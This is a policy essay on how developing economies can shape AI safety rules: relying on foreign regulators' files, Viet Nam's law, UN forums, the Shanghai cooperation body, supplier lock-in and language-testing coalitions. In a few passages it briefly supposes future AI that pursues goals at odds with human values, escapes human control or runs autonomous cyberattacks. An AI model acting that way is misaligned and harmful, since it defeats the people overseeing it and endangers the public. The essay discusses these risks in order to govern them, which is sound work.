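Small medicines regulators often rely on a larger regulator's review of a drug and do only the checks that depend on local conditions. An AI regulator could similarly publish a list of foreign documents it accepts, such as the technical file the EU requires for a high-risk system. For the frontier model that the system is built on, it could use the safety framework and transparency report that California has required the largest developers to publish since January 2026.

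The supplier would send the document, state which version of the product it covers, and list any differences in the version sold locally. It would also add test results in local languages and promise to report any recall or serious incident abroad. If this cut the review of a high-risk file from 40 hours to eight, a regulator with 100 files a year would save 3,200 hours, the work of two full-time specialists. Viet Nam's law encourages international recognition of assessment results, so its ministry could try this without a new statute.

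The foreign documents will rarely cover local languages. A file on how a hospital chatbot performs in German does not show whether the chatbot understands a Khmer speaker describing chest pain. The regulator would still have to require the kind of cheap local test described earlier.

When a small country relies on a large medicines regulator, an independent body has usually examined the evidence. Under the EU AI Act, however, many providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems. A regulator that accepts their files without asking who checked them may be relying only on the company's word.

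Some products will have no foreign file. A Ugandan company that connects a foreign model to the welfare ministry's records has made a new system that nobody in Europe has seen, and the model developer's report covers only the model. Even when a file exists, the EU does not generally require the developer to publish it, and the developer might leave a small market rather than hand it over.

Timing is a problem too. By December 2026, the EU had not yet begun to apply most of its duties on high-risk systems. Viet Nam's first deadline for existing systems is in March 2027, so some suppliers may have to write their files for Viet Nam before those for Europe.

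### Has any company changed its product?

Viet Nam has gone further than the other five countries in putting its law into practice. Its implementing decree took effect on 1 May and a further decision by the prime minister took effect on 15 August, according to the law firm MoFo. According to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), the online portal that providers must use to notify the ministry opened on 28 August, almost six months after the law took effect.

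All of this shows government activity, but not that any company has made a product safer. Better evidence would be a count of notifications, a suspended system, or a supplier fixing a fault in a hospital chatbot at an inspector's request. No such evidence seems to be public in Viet Nam or Peru. It is too early to call either law a failure, since most existing systems are still within their transition periods. If Viet Nam has still published no such evidence by the end of 2027, after both of its deadlines have passed, that will be a much stronger sign that the law is mostly unenforced.

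Researchers could start collecting better evidence now by choosing 20 chatbots and image generators available both in Viet Nam and in a neighbouring country without such a law. For each one, they would record whether it tells users that it is AI, whether its images carry a machine-readable mark and whether the company names a legal contact in Viet Nam. They would repeat the checks after the March and September deadlines. If labels appeared in both countries at once, European or Chinese rules would be a likelier cause than Vietnamese ones. A change only in Viet Nam would be good evidence that the law had worked. Two students could do the whole comparison in a week.

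## How much can developing economies influence international AI rules?

Developing economies influence AI rules unevenly. They have won changes to products sold in their own markets and put their concerns on international agendas, but there is little sign that they have changed how any company trains or releases a frontier model. A small regulator that accepts documents written for regulators in Brussels or California is relying on rules it had no part in writing.

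Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argued in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that developing economies could do more. The paper is about global catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of serious damage to human wellbeing worldwide, and particularly the risk from future AI that outperforms the best human experts and pursues goals at odds with human values. It proposes four ways these countries could reduce that risk: through the places where companies train models, the workers who rate models' answers, the developers who modify open models, and the negotiation of international rules.

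### Training sites, raters and open models

A government can set conditions on the use of computers in its territory. Abungu and colleagues proposed that India require anyone using a state supercomputer for a large training run to report it, and to pause if the model showed dangerous abilities and signs of misalignment. Private operators would have to check who their customers were, and inspectors could visit data centres at random.

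The evidence that frontier developers would train models in such countries was thin even in 2023. India's best supercomputer ranked 75th in the world. The paper put the minimum size for a suitable data centre at 10 megawatts, and inferred from a 10-megawatt solar farm that Amazon's South African site was large enough. But a solar farm produces perhaps a quarter of its peak output on average, so the farm's capacity is weak evidence of the site's size.

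Computing power is still concentrated elsewhere. The United States has about 75 per cent of the capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to the UN scientific panel's first report, as summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). All other countries, rich and poor, share the remaining 10 per cent or so. Abungu and colleagues also thought India was unlikely to lose access to the best chips. The Biden administration announced limits on chip exports to most countries, including India, in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped them that May. India could still attach safety conditions to the use of its national pool of GPUs, but these would bind Indian developers, not frontier companies.

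Governments that want investment also have little bargaining power. According to the paper, they will probably offer land and tax breaks to attract data centres. A government that has just offered these incentives is unlikely to then impose random inspections.

Making human feedback more expensive is the least convincing of the four proposals. Many of the people who rate models' answers work in countries such as Kenya. Abungu and colleagues suggest higher minimum wages, psychological support and taxes on the industry, partly because higher costs would make highly capable AI harder to build. At $15 a day, 1,000 Kenyan raters working 250 days a year would earn $3.75 million. Doubling their pay would cost about 0.1% of the $4 billion that Amazon said in 2023 it might invest in Anthropic.

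The paper acknowledges that leading companies may just pay. They could also move the work to another country or have AI models do the rating. Worse, a company that bought less feedback might first cut the ratings used to train models to refuse harmful requests in Hausa or Telugu. This approach is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe, although raters deserve better pay and support for their own sake.

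The proposal on open models is stronger, because the original developer no longer controls a model that people have downloaded. One method cited in the paper cut the memory needed to retrain a model with 65 billion weights from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, which fits on a single GPU. Abungu and colleagues propose requiring developers who retrain the most advanced open models to assess the risks and report them to a government agency. If the risks were severe, the developers would need approval before release.

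That would be a reasonable duty in India, which has many capable developers, but it would not affect someone who retrains the same model elsewhere. Even Viet Nam's AI law covers a model only as part of a system. Much of the paper's evidence on local talent also concerns Singapore, a high-income country.

### Lessons from climate and medicines

The paper's best evidence comes from earlier negotiations. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, India led developing countries in arguing that rich countries should carry the heavier burden. The agreement says developed countries should take the lead with economy-wide emissions cuts, and only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets.

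In June 2001, as HIV spread, the African Group at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and 17 other developing countries submitted a joint paper on patents and public health. That November, WTO members declared that governments could license cheaper copies of a drug without the patent owner's consent and decide the grounds for doing so. In August 2003, they let countries without drug factories import such copies.

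These were real victories, but the winners mostly gained freedom for themselves, to burn coal for longer or to override a patent. Limiting catastrophic AI risk requires restricting the most powerful companies and states. The paper's nuclear example is less encouraging on that point. Non-aligned countries pushed for a fairer review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons.

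The medicines coalition also had leverage because rich countries wanted to launch a new round of trade talks in 2001. The WTO decides by consensus, so poorer members could have blocked the launch. No AI forum yet gives poorer countries a comparable veto.

Abungu and colleagues worried that governments might see highly capable AI as essential for development and therefore support weaker rules. The consultations before the UN's July 2026 meeting in Geneva were consistent with this concern. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. But rich governments also took part in the ranking, and capacity can include people who know how to test a model.

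### What they have to bargain with

Developing economies have a large majority in the UN General Assembly, which in 2025 created both the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel. Their votes can therefore create a forum and set its subject, but they can't force a company or a powerful state to obey it.

Developing economies have achieved more through their markets, as the Grok blocks and Brazil's order to Meta showed. Brazil's order is also the clearest example of using data as leverage. Abungu and colleagues suggest that data laws could go further and force companies to train models in a country such as India. A company might instead leave out that country's data, which could make its models worse in the local languages.

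Governments have used minerals mainly to get money. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, stopped exporting it in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas to support the price. In June 2026, Argentina, El Salvador and Kazakhstan were among ten partners that joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The State Department then offered $1 million to $50 million for each of three cooperative agreements, starting with a pilot to speed up shipments through Panama's ports.

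No government seems to have made a public deal exchanging minerals or a data-centre site for a safety commitment. One possible deal would be for Argentina to ask American developers for safety test results in Spanish as part of a lithium supply agreement. This is a more realistic request than a veto over how the companies train their models, because it would require little of them.

### Are 118 countries still left out?

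In September 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI reported that 118 of the UN's 193 members had not taken part in any of seven major AI initiatives outside the UN. These initiatives ranged from the OECD's 2019 AI principles to the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Only seven countries, all rich, had taken part in all of them.

The figure is still a fair count for those seven initiatives, but it no longer reflects who takes part in international discussions. Delegations from 163 countries went to Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Assuming the delegations all came from UN members, they included at least 88 of the 118 countries outside the earlier initiatives, even if all 75 countries in those initiatives attended. Some 30 members apparently sent nobody, although Tanner and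 colleagues write that all 193 took part.

The figure of 118 was never a good measure of influence. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were not among the 118 because they signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but signing gave them no say over what any company released. Similarly, adding 88 newcomers to a meeting may not change the rules.

### What the forums can do

The table compares the main forums open to developing economies. The staff times are rough estimates for a country that takes part without hosting.

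| Forum | Members | Powers | Safety content | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members; 163 delegations in 2026 | Discussion and a summary by the co-chairs | One of four themes | Three to four weeks a year |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Reports without recommendations | Evidence on misuse, control and everyday harms | A few days to read the report |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 signatories | Cooperation projects and common approaches | Safe development is one aim among several | Perhaps a quarter of a post |
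| Delhi summit, February 2026 | Guests of the host | Voluntary declarations and company commitments | Usage data and tests in more languages | A few weeks |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Ten members; Kenya is the only developing economy | Joint tests, with no power over developers | Direct testing of models and agents | About four people, judging by Kenya |

The Dialogue's mandate is to discuss cooperation and share good practice, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. A speaker in a United Nations transcript said that Secretary-General António Guterres called in Geneva for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. These measures would have been a useful start on model risk.

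The co-chairs' summary is much less ambitious. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development if countries build capacity, the gaps in infrastructure and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Common tests for frontier models are not among them, although safe and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's four themes. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* adds that military use and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the discussion and that it is unclear how the talks will lead to action.

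Developing economies did help run the meeting. El Salvador's ambassador to the UN co-chaired it with Estonia's, and so helped decide what counted as agreement. But the General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The scientific panel has a three-year mandate and may have more influence. One of its co-chairs, Maria Ressa, is from the Philippines, and its members come from all five of the UN's regions. Its first report warned that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Small governments can read this advice for free, but the panel deliberately makes no recommendations, so others must turn its findings into rules. Its members could also ask for better evidence on AI failures in languages such as Luganda, which would help regulators everywhere.

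Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, can also reach AI companies through the AI for Good Global Commission, which he helped launch in July. It brings heads of state together with executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Anthropic and other companies. Namibia, Nigeria and Togo also have seats. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are offline, so a president who wanted to discuss safety would have to raise the subject.

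### The new organisation in Shanghai

Twenty-nine states signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Brazil, Russia, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more signed two weeks later, including Viet Nam, Tanzania and Togo, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). All eight except Georgia seem to have been among the 118. The organisation had 38 founding members by November.

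The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). According to Kazakhstan's notice on the draft, the organisation will work on common approaches to governance, standards and safe development, for civilian purposes only (Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI technologies among its objectives.

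None of these accounts mentions a power to inspect a developer, require a test or stop a release. The limit to civilian purposes also seems to exclude military AI.

It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. China was the first founding member to ratify it, in November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree accepting the agreement and may have confused the two.

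China proposed the organisation, hosts it and keeps the official copy of the agreement. It will also run the organisation for now, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. China's role gives the other 37 members a reason to press for clear rules on voting, money and publication before habits form. They could begin by asking for a safety test of a leading Chinese model in several members' languages, with the results published whatever they show. China's response would be better evidence of the organisation's independence than its charter is.

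Some Chinese experts have favoured a wider body. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a mostly Chinese group, called for a system centred on the UN. According to Russia's account, the Shanghai organisation will treat the UN as its central platform. The two ideas may therefore be compatible, but a small foreign ministry would still have to attend both sets of meetings.

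### Delhi and the international network

The Delhi summit is the best example of a developing economy setting an agenda. As host, India made access and languages central, and AI companies made their commitments on usage data and multilingual tests there. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a separate declaration. Both the commitments and the declaration were voluntary, and a host's influence weakens when the next summit is held elsewhere.

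Members of the international network of AI safety institutes test models, and a good test can affect what a developer fixes. But the network gives developing economies little say, since Kenya is the only one that belongs and other members have run the models.

### What comes with the offer?

Developing economies now have more technology suppliers to choose from. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) says that China, India and the Gulf states are all expanding what they offer, which challenges American leadership. More choice should make it easier to insist on safety conditions, but that depends on what the supplier is offering.

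A ministry that pays to use a chatbot through an interface can switch to another within weeks if it has kept its own data and test questions. But the supplier can also withdraw the chatbot, or the supplier's government can force it to. India's long wait for Mythos showed the problem. In a July 2026 article, Cameron Kerry, who co-wrote the Brookings briefing on the summer's summits, argued that the Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models had hurt the administration's own hopes of exporting American AI.

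An open model avoids this problem, though the government then has to watch for misuse itself.

A donated data centre ties a country to its supplier for years. The chips may last five years, local engineers learn one company's software, and the country may need the supplier for repairs. If the agreement also requires ministries to use the supplier's models, they lose the right to switch that a careful purchasing contract would give them. A government should therefore negotiate the chips and the models separately.

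Adding suppliers may bring less independence than it appears to. A data centre paid for by a Gulf company may run on American chips that need an American export licence. India can offer training and software, but no frontier model of its own.

Political statements can also make a government cautious about regulating AI. At the June Pax Silica summit, 34 countries joined the United States in backing a pro-growth approach to AI. The initiative's founding declaration isn't binding, so a partner can still pass a strict AI law, but a minister who hopes for part of the American fund may prefer to delay one.

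The best protection is to put safety conditions into a general purchasing rule before any supplier makes an offer. Because the rule would apply equally to American, Chinese, Indian and Emirati products, no supplier could call it a hostile act. A minister would also find it harder to trade the rule away for a free data centre.

### Align, diversify or form a coalition?

The case for aligning with one power is mostly practical. A country with three AI specialists cannot manage contracts and diplomatic relations with three powers. A close partner might offer money, training and early warnings about dangerous models. But the partner's interest in safety may not last, as ASEAN's dealings with the United States suggest.

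A country that deals with several suppliers keeps the option to leave any one of them. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and is also a founding member of the Shanghai organisation, so joining one has not yet excluded a country from the other. Brazil signed the Shanghai agreement a month after attending the G7 summit as a guest. Using several suppliers works well for countries with large markets or scarce minerals, but smaller states gain less because each new supplier adds another system to test. Governments may also use the competition between suppliers to get cheaper chips without ever asking for better safety.

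For most developing economies, a coalition on one issue looks like the better way to influence safety rules. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* argues that states usually start governing a new technology with narrow, practical steps and build on them, as they did in civil aviation and nuclear safety, rather than beginning with a comprehensive system. The medicines coalition also kept to one specific request, and although its members disagreed about much else, they won the main point in less than five months.

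An AI coalition could start with safety testing in more languages, because rich countries have little reason to do this work for it. Its members would ask every frontier developer to publish safety results in 30 widely spoken languages before each major release. On the earlier assumptions, testing one low-resource language costs about $280, so testing all 30 would cost $8,400, plus the cost of writing and translating the prompts. The companies' promises in Delhi were a step in this direction, but they still need a deadline and a list of languages.

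The coalition would also need leverage, which could come from withholding government purchases. India, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have more than two billion people between them. If their health and welfare ministries all refused to buy products built on a model without published results, developers that ignored them would lose business. Each government could do this through its own contracts, without ratifying a treaty.

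Better language tests would do little about a model that escapes human control or helps criminals attack a bank from abroad. For those dangers, the coalition could borrow GCSP's idea of a shared definition of a critical incident, which would include stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and a significant loss of control, and a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting one. It should also ask that the developer be required to warn every country where the model is on sale, as well as its own government. India, Kenya, Brazil and Egypt were among the guests when G7 leaders discussed incident sharing in June, so those four could propose a joint text in New York in May.
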